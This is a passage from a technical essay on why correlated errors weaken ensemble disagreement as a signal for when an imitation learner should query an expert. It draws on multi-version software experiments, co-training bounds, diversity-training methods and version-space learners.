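A stall is therefore unlikely to last unless training leads almost every possible predictor to the same mistake. Shared data and a shared bias toward simple features could cause this. The predictors' errors in a given state would still be independent, because the seeds are drawn separately, but that independence would do little to end the stall.

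Even moderate differences in difficulty between inputs matter if the required reliability is high. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which no more than 10 per cent of the programs fail on any one input, and none fail on about 99 per cent of inputs. Majority voting among five versions reduces the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would fall by more than five if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

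Adding versions can even make a majority vote worse. If 60 per cent of the possible programs fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to outvote the correct ones. A rule that requires unanimity avoids this, since θ(s)^M falls with every predictor added. A variance threshold lacks this advantage, because one dissenting predictor adds less to the variance of a larger ensemble. In the steering example, one correct predictor among five was enough to trigger a query. One among fifty produces a variance of only 0.0096, below the threshold of 0.02. If 99 per cent of possible predictors turn right, the chance of a query at the bend is 4.9 per cent with five predictors and 1.4 per cent with fifty.

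Different development methods can improve on this model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function. Two versions made by methods A and B then fail together with probability

p_A · p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Suppose predictor A errs in 20 per cent of night-time states and never by day, B errs in 20 per cent of daytime states and never at night, and half the driving is at night. Each errs in 10 per cent of states, but they never err together, so they do better than independent predictors would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, likewise concludes that deliberately different designs could in theory do better than independent ones. This requires the states that are hard for one design to be easy for the other, which different seeds alone do not bring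 about.

### How correlation hides error in a continuous action

A steering angle is a number, so predictors can be partly wrong together. Write each predictor's error as a common bias b plus a deviation with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two predictors' deviations. The squared difference between two predictions is then 2(1 − ρ)σ² on average. The variance of an ensemble is half the average squared difference between its members, so its expected value is

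(1 − ρ)σ².

At ρ = 0.95, the expected variance is a twentieth of σ², and the common bias b does not show in it at all.

This formula applies to the usual sample variance, which divides by M − 1. Dividing by M, as in the steering example, multiplies the result by (M − 1)/M. For five predictors with σ = 0.4 and no common bias, that gives the following values:

| Correlation ρ | Expected variance | Expected squared error of the mean |
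|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| 0.95 | 0.0064 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.160 |

The last two columns add up to σ², or 0.16, in every row, in line with Krogh and Vedelsby's equation. As the correlation rises, the variance, which the learner can measure, falls, and the mean action's squared error, which it cannot measure, grows by the same amount. At ρ = 0, the expected variance is more than six times the query threshold of 0.02. At ρ = 0.95, it is about a third of the threshold, although the mean action's squared error is almost five times as large as at ρ = 0.

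No threshold can make up for a bias that all the predictors share. Lowering the threshold could make up for correlation if ρ were known and the same everywhere. The threshold would have to be divided by 20 for a correlation of 0.95 and by 100 for 0.99. But ρ may be highest in the unfamiliar states where queries are most needed. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the probability of identical wrong outputs probably varies with the input.

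The same shared error can count as correlation or as bias, depending on which cases are averaged. When all the predictors steer too far right at one bend, their shared error there is a bias. Over many bends where they err together, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the average bias may be zero and the shared error appears as a high ρ. An average correlation over many states is therefore a poor guide to the size of the shared error at any one state.

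### When agreement does bound error

Agreement between predictors is much better evidence when they use different information. *Co-training* uses mostly unlabelled examples that each have two descriptions, called *views*, and trains a separate classifier on each view. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the words in links pointing to it.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves that the rate at which the two classifiers disagree can set an upper limit on their error. The main assumption is that the views are independent given the right label. For example, if a page is known to be a course homepage, the words on it must give no further information about the words in the links.

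A case with two labels shows why this helps. Let both classifiers err with probability p, whatever the right label is. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so the disagreement rate is

d = 2p(1 − p).

As long as p is at most one half, d is at least as large as p. A low disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels, therefore means a low error rate. But d is 0.18 both when p = 0.1 and when p = 0.9, where both classifiers have mostly swapped the two labels. Distinguishing these cases requires labelled examples, although a few are enough.

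The theorem covers any number of labels and allows a classifier to output no label on some examples. For each label, d is now the share of disagreements among the cases where the second classifier outputs that label and the first also outputs one. If d is below one half for every label and there are enough unlabelled examples, the first classifier's error rate on the corresponding true class is at most about d/(1 − 2d). Disagreement of 2 per cent, for example, limits the error to about 2.1 per cent. The bound is looser with fewer examples or more complex classifiers and, as in the simple case, holds only up to a reordering of the labels. The proof relies on the label being the only connection between the two views, so classifiers that agree must both have picked up information about it.

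An ordinary imitation ensemble does not meet this assumption, because all its predictors receive the same camera image. Predictors with different sensors may not meet it either, because the same conditions can affect several sensors at once. For example, two bends can both require a left turn, while heavy rain at one of them degrades both the camera and the laser scanner. States with the same right action then differ in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the predictors tend to fail in the same states.

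The theorem also assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, whereas a robot's actions change which states it visits. The theorem limits only the average error, so a bound of 2 per cent still allows the predictors to be wrong every time at a bend that makes up 1 per cent of the data. Even if the views were independent, a low overall rate of disagreement would not show that agreement at this bend is safe to trust.

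Dasgupta and colleagues call the independence assumption "rather strong" and say it holds at best approximately in practice. Steven Abney showed in 2002 that the disagreement rate still bounds the error under a weaker condition. But Muslea, Minton and Knoblock point out in *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2006) that this condition is purely theoretical and comes with no explanation of what it means in practice.

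### Querying where two views disagree

Muslea and colleagues used the same setting for active learning. Their method, *co-testing*, which they had introduced in *Selective Sampling With Redundant Views*, works as follows:

1. Train one classifier on each view, using the few labelled examples.
2. Apply the classifiers to all the unlabelled examples and find the *contention points*, where their predictions differ.
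3. Ask for the label of one contention point, add it to the labelled data, and go back to step 1.

At a contention point, at least one classifier must be wrong, so every label corrects a mistake. A learner that asks about its least confident predictions has no such guarantee, since many of them may be right. On tasks such as classifying web pages and recognising advertisements, Muslea and colleagues found that co-testing clearly outperformed active learners that pool all the features. For advertisements, one view was the text associated with an image, and the other was properties such as its width and height.

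When both views predict the same wrong label for an example, that example is not a contention point, so co-testing never queries it. Uncorrelated views make such errors rarer but do not reveal the ones that remain.

Some versions of co-testing also use a *weak view*, which is sufficient only for learning a concept broader or narrower than the intended one. For example, the sender of an email may indicate whether it is about work, but not which work folder it belongs in. Muslea and colleagues use the weak view to choose among the contention points, preferring those where it contradicts both main views. When the main views agree, the weak view's disagreement does not trigger a query, because it disagrees with them too often. A robot's designer would face the same choice with any rough additional signal. Ignoring the signal when the main predictors agree reduces the number of labels needed,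 but the signal may be the only sign of a shared error.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs have independent errors. They note that some systems already acted only when two such programs agreed. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for too long. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and counting the output as correct whenever the versions agreed.

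Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each run produces 241 true-or-false results. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

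Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with two or more failures. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

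One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, we would expect them to fail together on fewer than one input. Using the Irvine program to check the Virginia one would have helped only where they failed in different ways.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, not to the specification. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts were hardest,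 as would be expected if difficulty varies from input to input.

Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may be another cause, because they may catch mistakes in a single version more easily than mistakes shared by several versions. Queries based on disagreement may filter a learner's errors in the same way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

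### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that a more rigorous development process, with professional methods and more testing, would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in one of the critics' experiments, although they conceded that that experiment's inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the program failures of a participant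 with more than ten years of professional programming experience were correlated with those of a student with none.

Critics also said the problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification had six pages and the one in their own later experiment had 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and variables, which left its programmers less freedom. They added that the critics' experiment did not test statistically whether failures were independent. According to their reply, a NASA project with 20 versions from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test this and also rejected independence.

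Knight and Leveson counted programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, which matters more for a learner than for a voting system. They defend this by arguing that a system without a correct majority cannot provide its service. But a learner that asks when its predictors disagree is protected if they are wrong in different ways, so the figure of 1,255 may overstate how often such a learner would take a wrong action. Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, and the outcome was the same. Since each result is true or false, two programs that are wrong about the same result must agree on it.

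In Knight and Leveson's experiment, redundancy still reduced the average failure rate, from 700 per million inputs for one program to about 40 per million for a vote of three. Given the programs' individual failure counts, independent failures would have reduced it to about one per million. Similarly, agreement among an ensemble of predictors may be useful evidence that an action is correct, but far weaker evidence than p^M suggests.

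### Programs written by AI

AI models have since made such experiments much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

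Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. The average for groups was still about a third of the single-program figure because in some groups most members failed on the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, which is the closer parallel to an imitation ensemble, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the improvement possible with independent failures.

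At least for programs, separate development therefore does not guarantee independent errors, even when the developers are different people or different models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

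Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers must instead assess how strongly the versions in a particular system depend on each other, which they describe as hard. It is especially hard for a learner that queries only when its predictors disagree, because it requests no labels in the states where they agree.

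## Can predictors be made to err independently?

Training predictors separately does not make their errors independent, but an engineer can choose what to vary between them. A query rule can also work without fully independent errors, as long as the predictors disagree in the states where the learner would act wrongly, even if all of them are wrong there.

### Seeds, samples and designs

Most neural ensembles vary only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. This makes the members' predictions differ, but errors caused by the shared demonstrations or labels remain.

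*Bootstrapping*, the random resampling that ThriftyDAgger uses, also varies the data. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is ineffective for ensembles of deep networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods like this, which weaken the individual networks to make them differ, usually make the combined prediction worse. Both findings are about accuracy, not how well disagreement between the networks reveals errors.

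Predictors can also differ in design. Abe and colleagues combined 304 separately trained image classifiers into more than 1,000 ensembles, some with a single design and others with several. Mixing designs helped slightly, but using more powerful networks helped much more, even though such networks often disagree less. Predictors with different pretraining at least don't inherit the same mapping from images to features, although language models from different developers still share many errors. Different sensors can supply missing information. None of these changes corrects a gap in the demonstrations or a consistent error in the labels.

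### Fixed random functions

Bootstrapping can fail completely when all the labels are the same, as in the recordings of a straight road. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions. If the program has received no rewards, every resampled data set contains only zeros. The whole ensemble may then predict zero reward everywhere, including in states the program has never visited, so the predictions give the program no reason to explore them.

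Their remedy adds a different random function to each predictor:

1. For predictor k, create a network p_k with random weights and never train it.
2. Give the predictor its own version of the data, by bootstrapping or by adding noise to the labels.
3. Train a second network f_k so that the sum f_k(x) + p_k(x) matches the labels.
4. Use the sum as the prediction.

In labelled states, the trained network f_k learns to cancel the fixed function p_k, so the predictors agree. In other states, f_k is not trained to cancel p_k, so the predictors can disagree. Suppose five predictors have learned to go straight, and at the first bend their fixed functions output −0.30, −0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. If the trained networks output zero there, the variance is 0.058, almost three times the threshold of 0.02 in the steering example, and the learner queries the expert. If the trained networks still cancel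 half of each function, the variance is only 0.0145 and the learner does not query. Larger fixed functions would make it query in this case too, but they would also raise the variance in unfamiliar states that the learner handles well.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the range of models that remain plausible given the data and the initial assumptions. There is no such proof for neural networks, so Osband and colleagues tested the procedure with neural networks on problems that require exploration. In one, an agent falls through a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each step. The agent earns the reward only if it moves right every time, and each move to the right incurs a small penalty. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N attempts to find the reward.

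One test compared ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows. Only the ensemble with fixed random functions succeeded on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Pulling each network's weights towards their random starting values instead had little or no benefit. In a second test, which required swinging up a pole on a cart, only the ensemble with fixed random functions ever earned a positive reward.

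These experiments show that fixed functions can preserve useful disagreement where the data provide none, but not that the disagreement is largest where an imitation learner would be most wrong. Fixed functions also don't correct errors caused by missing inputs or wrong labels.

### Training for disagreement on unlabelled states

A more direct method rewards predictors for disagreeing on examples that have no labels. *D-BAT*, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), first trains a predictor h₁ in the usual way. It then trains a second predictor, h₂, to minimise

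L(h₂; x, y) + α·A(h₁, h₂; x̃).

The first term is the error on a labelled example x with label y. The second penalises agreement with h₁ on an unlabelled example x̃ from a different distribution, and α sets the weight of that penalty. With two possible actions, left and right, A can be

−log[p₁(left)·p₂(right) + p₁(right)·p₂(left)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the predictors assign to each action. The bracket is the chance that they would choose differently if each drew an action at random.

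Suppose again that every left-hand bend in the recordings has a warning sign, and h₁ has learned to steer by the sign. At a left-hand bend without one, h₁ predicts "right" with probability 0.99. The penalty is 3.92 if h₂ does the same, and 0.02 if h₂ predicts "left" with probability 0.99. If h₂ steers by the curve of the road, it gets the lower penalty and still fits all the labels, so training now favours this rule, which h₂ might not otherwise have learned.

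*DivDis*, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), trains several predictors at once and then chooses between them. In simplified notation, the training objective is

Σᵢ L(hᵢ; x, y) + λ₁ Σᵢ<ⱼ I(hᵢ, hⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(hᵢ).

I is the mutual information between two predictors' outputs on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much knowing one output helps to predict the other. R keeps each predictor's mix of answers close to a chosen mix, so that a predictor can't reduce I by always giving the same answer. A few labels from the new distribution then determine which predictor to keep. For an imitation learner, these labels would come from queries to the expert.

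Both methods need unlabelled examples from the region where the predictors should disagree. On the recorded roads, steering by the sign and steering by the curve give the same answers, and a predictor that departs from those answers fits the labels worse. The two rules differ only at a bend without a sign. If the unlabelled examples contain nothing like that bend, the penalty does not push the predictors apart there.

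A robot can collect such examples easily, because it can save the camera images from its own runs even when it does not query the expert. After the car has driven through the bend once, its images could be added to the unlabelled set. The next round of training could then make the predictors disagree on those images, and the learner would query the expert the next time it reached the bend. This would not prevent the first mistake, but it could stop the mistake from repeating indefinitely. Neither paper tests this procedure.

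Forcing predictors to disagree can also make them less accurate. Error independence concerns mistakes once the right action is known, whereas mutual information also counts agreement on correct answers. If half the unlabelled bends go left and half go right, two perfect predictors have the highest possible mutual information, one bit, so minimising it pushes at least one of them away from the right answers. This matters less in DivDis, which uses labels to choose a predictor afterwards, than in a system that averages all of them.

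The evidence for both methods comes mainly from classification. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports substantially higher performance when several rules fit the labelled data. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found no consistent benefit from training networks to disagree, except in small networks or when additional training data were available. Unlabelled examples from the new region count as additional data.

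### One policy for each possible explanation

An engineer can also build a different explanation of the expert's behaviour into each predictor. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) presents such a method for learners that mistake something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on fits the recordings almost perfectly. But when the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian.

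Oddly, this error makes the learner perform worse when it has more information. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings more accurately but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in which giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions on recorded data but raised its average number of collisions in driving tests from 3.38 to 6.49.

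Copying the previous action is one form of this error, and an ordinary ensemble can share it. To prevent that, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every set of inputs that might be the true causes of the expert's action. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ sets. A list G of ones and zeros marks which variables a policy may use, and a single network represents all the policies. The method works as follows:

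1. For each training example with state X and expert action A, pick G at random and replace the excluded variables with zeros. Train the network f to minimise the average over G of ℓ(f([X⊙G, G]), A), where ℓ is the prediction error and X⊙G is the state with those variables removed.
2. Run a mixture of the policies and record the states it visits.
3. In each state, calculate the disagreement D(X), the average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)). This measures how far each policy's action probabilities are from those of the mixture.
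4. Query the expert in the states with the highest D(X).
5. Keep the set of inputs whose policy best predicts the expert's answers.

With only two variables, the pedestrian and the brake light, the four policies would behave like this:

| Inputs the policy may use | Pedestrian ahead, light off | No pedestrian, light on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Brakes | Drives on |
| Brake light | Drives on | Brakes |
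| Both | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Neither | Same action as in every other state | Same action as in every other state |

The recordings contain few such states, because the light and the pedestrian usually appear together, but they become common when the policies drive. The pedestrian and brake-light policies then disagree, the learner queries the expert, and the answer "brake" supports the pedestrian policy. Five ordinary networks might all rely on the light, in which case they would agree and the learner would never query the expert. Here, half of the policies cannot use the light, so the disagreement does not depend on lucky starting weights.

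The method found the correct inputs in two control tasks, driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). It also earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. To earn similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. This is direct evidence that disagreement can guide queries well when the predictors represent different explanations.

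Querying the expert did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy will play. A second version of the method runs the policies and compares their total rewards instead of querying the expert. In Pong and one other game, this version matched a policy trained without the misleading input.

The method also needs input variables that separate causes from distractions. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar variables together by a random rotation, the reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Images have no such variables, so in the Atari games another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty variables give about a billion possible sets, so the method tests only a sample of them and fits one weight for each variable, which assumes that the variables' contributions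 add up.

Errors caused by missing inputs or by gaps in the demonstrations remain in every policy. All the policies also share one network and one set of labels.

Later work has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out that de Haan and colleagues tested their method in simplified environments with a deliberately added distraction. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading variables without querying the expert, by changing the state in which a run starts. They demonstrate this on two simple control systems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), current robot policies still make the same kind of error, for example by tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring the instruction.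 So far each case has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another case. The general remedy is to query the expert during the learner's own runs, as DAgger does, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

### Random labels across the state space

The method of de Haan and colleagues works only if one of the candidate policies is close to the expert's. This is a form of *realizability*, the assumption that the expert's policy is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Li and Zhang drop this assumption in *Ensemble-based Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) and its revised version, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024). They instead assume that the learner can sample states from a distribution d₀ that covers every state its policies might reach.

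Each round of their algorithm, MFTPL-P, has four steps:

1. For each predictor, draw a random number of states from d₀ and give each one a random action as its label.
2. Train the predictor on these examples together with all the expert's labels so far.
3. Run the ensemble, choosing each action with a probability equal to the share of predictors that favour it.
4. Query the expert about a random sample of the visited states and add the answers to the data.

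The predictors agree where the expert has provided many labels, because these outweigh the random ones. Where there are few or no expert labels, each predictor may follow different random labels. The ensemble then tries different actions in different runs and visits a wider range of states.

The coverage assumption states that for every policy π the learner might use and every state s,

d_π(s) ≤ d₀(s)/σ,

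where d_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in s, and σ is a number between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.01 and some policy would spend 10 per cent of its time at a bend, d₀ must choose that bend at least 0.1 per cent of the time. Random labels will therefore reach the bend eventually, even if the expert never drove there.

In return, the learner gets a guarantee for any finite set of policies, provided an ordinary training routine can find the best fit to a given data set. In the notation of DAgger's guarantee, with N rounds of training,

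J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·(ε′ + R/N).

R is the *regret*, the total error of the policies used in training minus the total error of the best single policy on the same states. Li and Zhang prove that with high probability R grows no faster than the square root of N, so R/N shrinks towards zero. Poor coverage weakens the bound. If σ is 16 times smaller, the part of the bound that depends on σ doubles, and the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy quadruples.

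This guarantee does not apply to a learner that queries only when its predictors disagree. In MFTPL-P, the expert labels states chosen at random from the learner's runs. Differences among the predictors affect where the learner goes but not which of the visited states are labeled, so if the predictors share an error at a bend the car often visits, the expert will eventually label a state there.

A suitable d₀ is also hard to obtain, because it must include the states that poor policies would reach. In tests on four simulated walking and running tasks, Li and Zhang used states from ten earlier DAgger runs, which they acknowledge gave their method an unfair advantage. Drawing states uniformly from the whole state space worked less well on the two tasks where it was tested.

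They therefore also tested Bootstrap-DAgger, which gives each predictor a bootstrap sample and needs no covering distribution. With a single predictor, it did worse than DAgger because resampling leaves out many examples. With five, it did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in every comparison except one, where DAgger was about as good. Increasing the ensemble to 25 predictors brought little further improvement.

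The improvement could have come from averaging five predictions or from collecting better data. To find out which, Li and Zhang trained a single network on the data the five-member ensemble had collected, and it performed as well as the ensemble. Five bootstrapped networks trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. The benefit therefore came from the states the ensemble had visited, which suggests that bootstrapping can help data collection even if it does little for accuracy on a fixed data set.

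### Committees of near-optimal models

For some simple types of model, a computer can list every one that fits the data almost as well as the best. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, do this with small decision trees, which classify an example through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They score each tree as

L = error rate on the labelled data + c × number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and c is a small penalty for complexity. The committee contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score. In the main version of the method, each tree's vote has a weight proportional to exp(−βL), so better trees count for more, and β determines by how much. The learner then requests the label of the example on which the weighted vote is most divided.

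Listing every near-optimal tree removes one source of chance, since training can no longer miss some of them. On 20 real data sets, the method often reached 70 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy with fewer than half the labels that random choice needed. Committees of randomly varied trees sometimes did as well, but on some data sets they needed more than twice as many labels as random choice.

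Even a complete list of near-optimal models contains only those that score close to the best one. If every label is "go straight", the best tree has one leaf and no errors, so its score is c. A tree with two leaves scores at least 2c, so it joins the committee only if ε is at least 1. Nguyen and colleagues increase ε until the committee has at least two trees, but a second tree that also predicts "go straight" everywhere adds no disagreement. Their method of listing every near-optimal model also works only for small trees, and they leave other types of model to future work, so it cannot yet be used on a robot that steers by camera images.

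### False and harmful diversity

The simplest way to obtain more disagreement is to include it in the training objective. Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, study an objective that, for squared errors, amounts to

average of (vᵢ − f)² − γ × variance of the predictions.

Each predictor trains alone when γ = 0. When γ = 1, the objective equals the squared error of the mean prediction, by Krogh and Vedelsby's equation, so the ensemble trains as if it were a single model. Buschjäger and colleagues found that small networks do better with joint training and large ones with separate training.

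Jeffares and colleagues explain why joint training can fail. In what they call *learner collusion*, some predictors shift their outputs up and others down by the same total amount, which increases the variance without changing the mean. The apparent diversity reduces error on the training data but does not carry over to new data. In their tests on ImageNet, joint training was worse than separate training for all eight network designs. With five networks of one common design, accuracy was 62.7 per cent after joint training and 68.1 per cent after separate training.

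Collusion would be particularly misleading for a query rule. In the steering example, the five predictors output 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31 at the bend, and their variance is 0.00012. If training adds fixed offsets of −0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0.2, the mean is still 0.30 but the variance rises to 0.034, well above the threshold. But the offsets also add about 0.032 to the variance in every familiar state where the predictors used to agree. The learner would query the expert everywhere, and raising the threshold to stop these queries would hide the error at the bend again.

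Even real diversity can make a strong ensemble worse. Abe and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers with various rewards or penalties for disagreement among their members. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are confident and right on most examples, so forcing them to differ mostly makes correct predictions wrong. Penalising disagreement often did no harm.

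*Swarm Behavior Cloning* deliberately reduces disagreement in imitation learning. Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Swarm Behavior Cloning*, observed that separately trained policies differ most in states with few examples, which is what a query rule needs. But in such states the average of their actions can be worse than every single one of them. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

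Σᵢ (πᵢ(s) − a)² + τ Σₖ Σᵢ<ⱼ (hᵢₖ(s) − hⱼₖ(s))².

The first sum is the usual error against the expert's action a. The second penalises differences between the policies' internal features hᵢₖ in each layer k, and τ sets the strength of this penalty.

In tests on eight simulated tasks, the penalty reduced the differences between the policies' actions by between 11 and almost 44 per cent. Performance rose considerably on the larger tasks. On HalfCheetah with eight demonstrations, the method scored 0.72, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary ensemble, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert. The method did not query the expert, so the tests do not show how it would affect a query rule. If all the differences shrank by 44 per cent, the variance would fall to about 31 per cent of its original value. A disagreement of 0.03 would then become 0.009, too low to trigger a query in the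 steering example.

Choosing good actions and producing informative disagreement can therefore require different ensembles. An engineer could control the robot with one accurate policy or a closely aligned group, and use a more varied group only to decide when to query. This would take more computation, but forced errors in the second group would lead to extra queries instead of bad actions.

### The cost of needless queries

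Those extra queries can use up a limited query budget. Suppose a robot visits 10,000 states, of which 2,000 are unfamiliar, and it would act wrongly in 100 of the unfamiliar ones. If random functions make the predictors disagree in all 2,000, the learner finds every error, but 95 per cent of its queries are needless. If it can make only 100 queries, and disagreement does not distinguish the states where it would err from the other unfamiliar ones, it would find about five of the errors.

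Disagreement is more useful when it reflects uncertainty about the action and not just novelty. A new colour of road sign may make a state look unfamiliar without changing the right way to steer. Osband and colleagues make a similar point about methods that explore the least-visited states. Even in a simple linear problem, a state's rarity is a poor guide to uncertainty about the best action. Predictors trained on the task can learn to ignore irrelevant differences, although an added random function may still respond to them. De Haan and colleagues' policies avoid many of these wasted queries, because each disagreement is between two possible explanations of the expert's behaviour and the expert's answer helps to choose between them.

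Some disagreements between predictors persist no matter how many labels the learner receives. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the true boundary between the classes depended on a weighted sum of many inputs, which a small tree can only approximate. The near-optimal trees approximated it in different ways, and the learner kept querying examples on which they disagreed. The committee of near-optimal trees still did better than the committees of randomly varied trees, but all the tree committees did worse than choosing examples at random.

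## When can a learner be guaranteed to ask before it errs?

The methods so far try to make a few predictors differ in useful ways. In another approach, which doesn't require independence, the learner keeps every policy the expert might plausibly be following and acts only where all of them agree. If this set includes the expert's true policy, the policies cannot all agree on a wrong action, because the true one predicts the right action. An ordinary ensemble is only a small sample of the plausible policies and rarely includes the true one.

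In the simplest case, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner starts with a finite list of policies that includes the expert's. After each label, it discards every policy that predicted a different action. The remaining policies, which match all the labels so far, form the *version space*. If they all predict the same action, the learner takes it. Otherwise it queries the expert, and the label rules out at least one policy. A learner that starts with 1,000 policies therefore makes at most 999 queries and never takes a wrong action.

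The guarantee holds even in unfamiliar states and however strongly the policies' errors are correlated. In the steering example, the learner would still query if 999 policies turned right at the bend, because the expert's policy turns left. But the guarantee depends entirely on realizability, the assumption that the expert's policy is on the list.

### Acting on the lowest probability

Real experts vary their actions, so one surprising action does not prove a policy wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend the idea to experts who act partly at random. They also drop the usual assumption that runs restart, which for a self-driving car would mean getting a new car after every crash. Their learner works as follows:

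1. Give every candidate policy π a prior weight w(π), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. After each query, multiply each policy's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's action, then rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1. Steps where the learner acted alone do not change the weights.
3. Rank the policies by weight. Keep a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it. These policies form the *top set*.
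4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to it, and take the action with that probability.
5. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, query the expert and carry out the expert's action.

Suppose the top set contains three policies and there are two possible actions:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
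| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Policy 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest probability | 0.6 | 0.1 |

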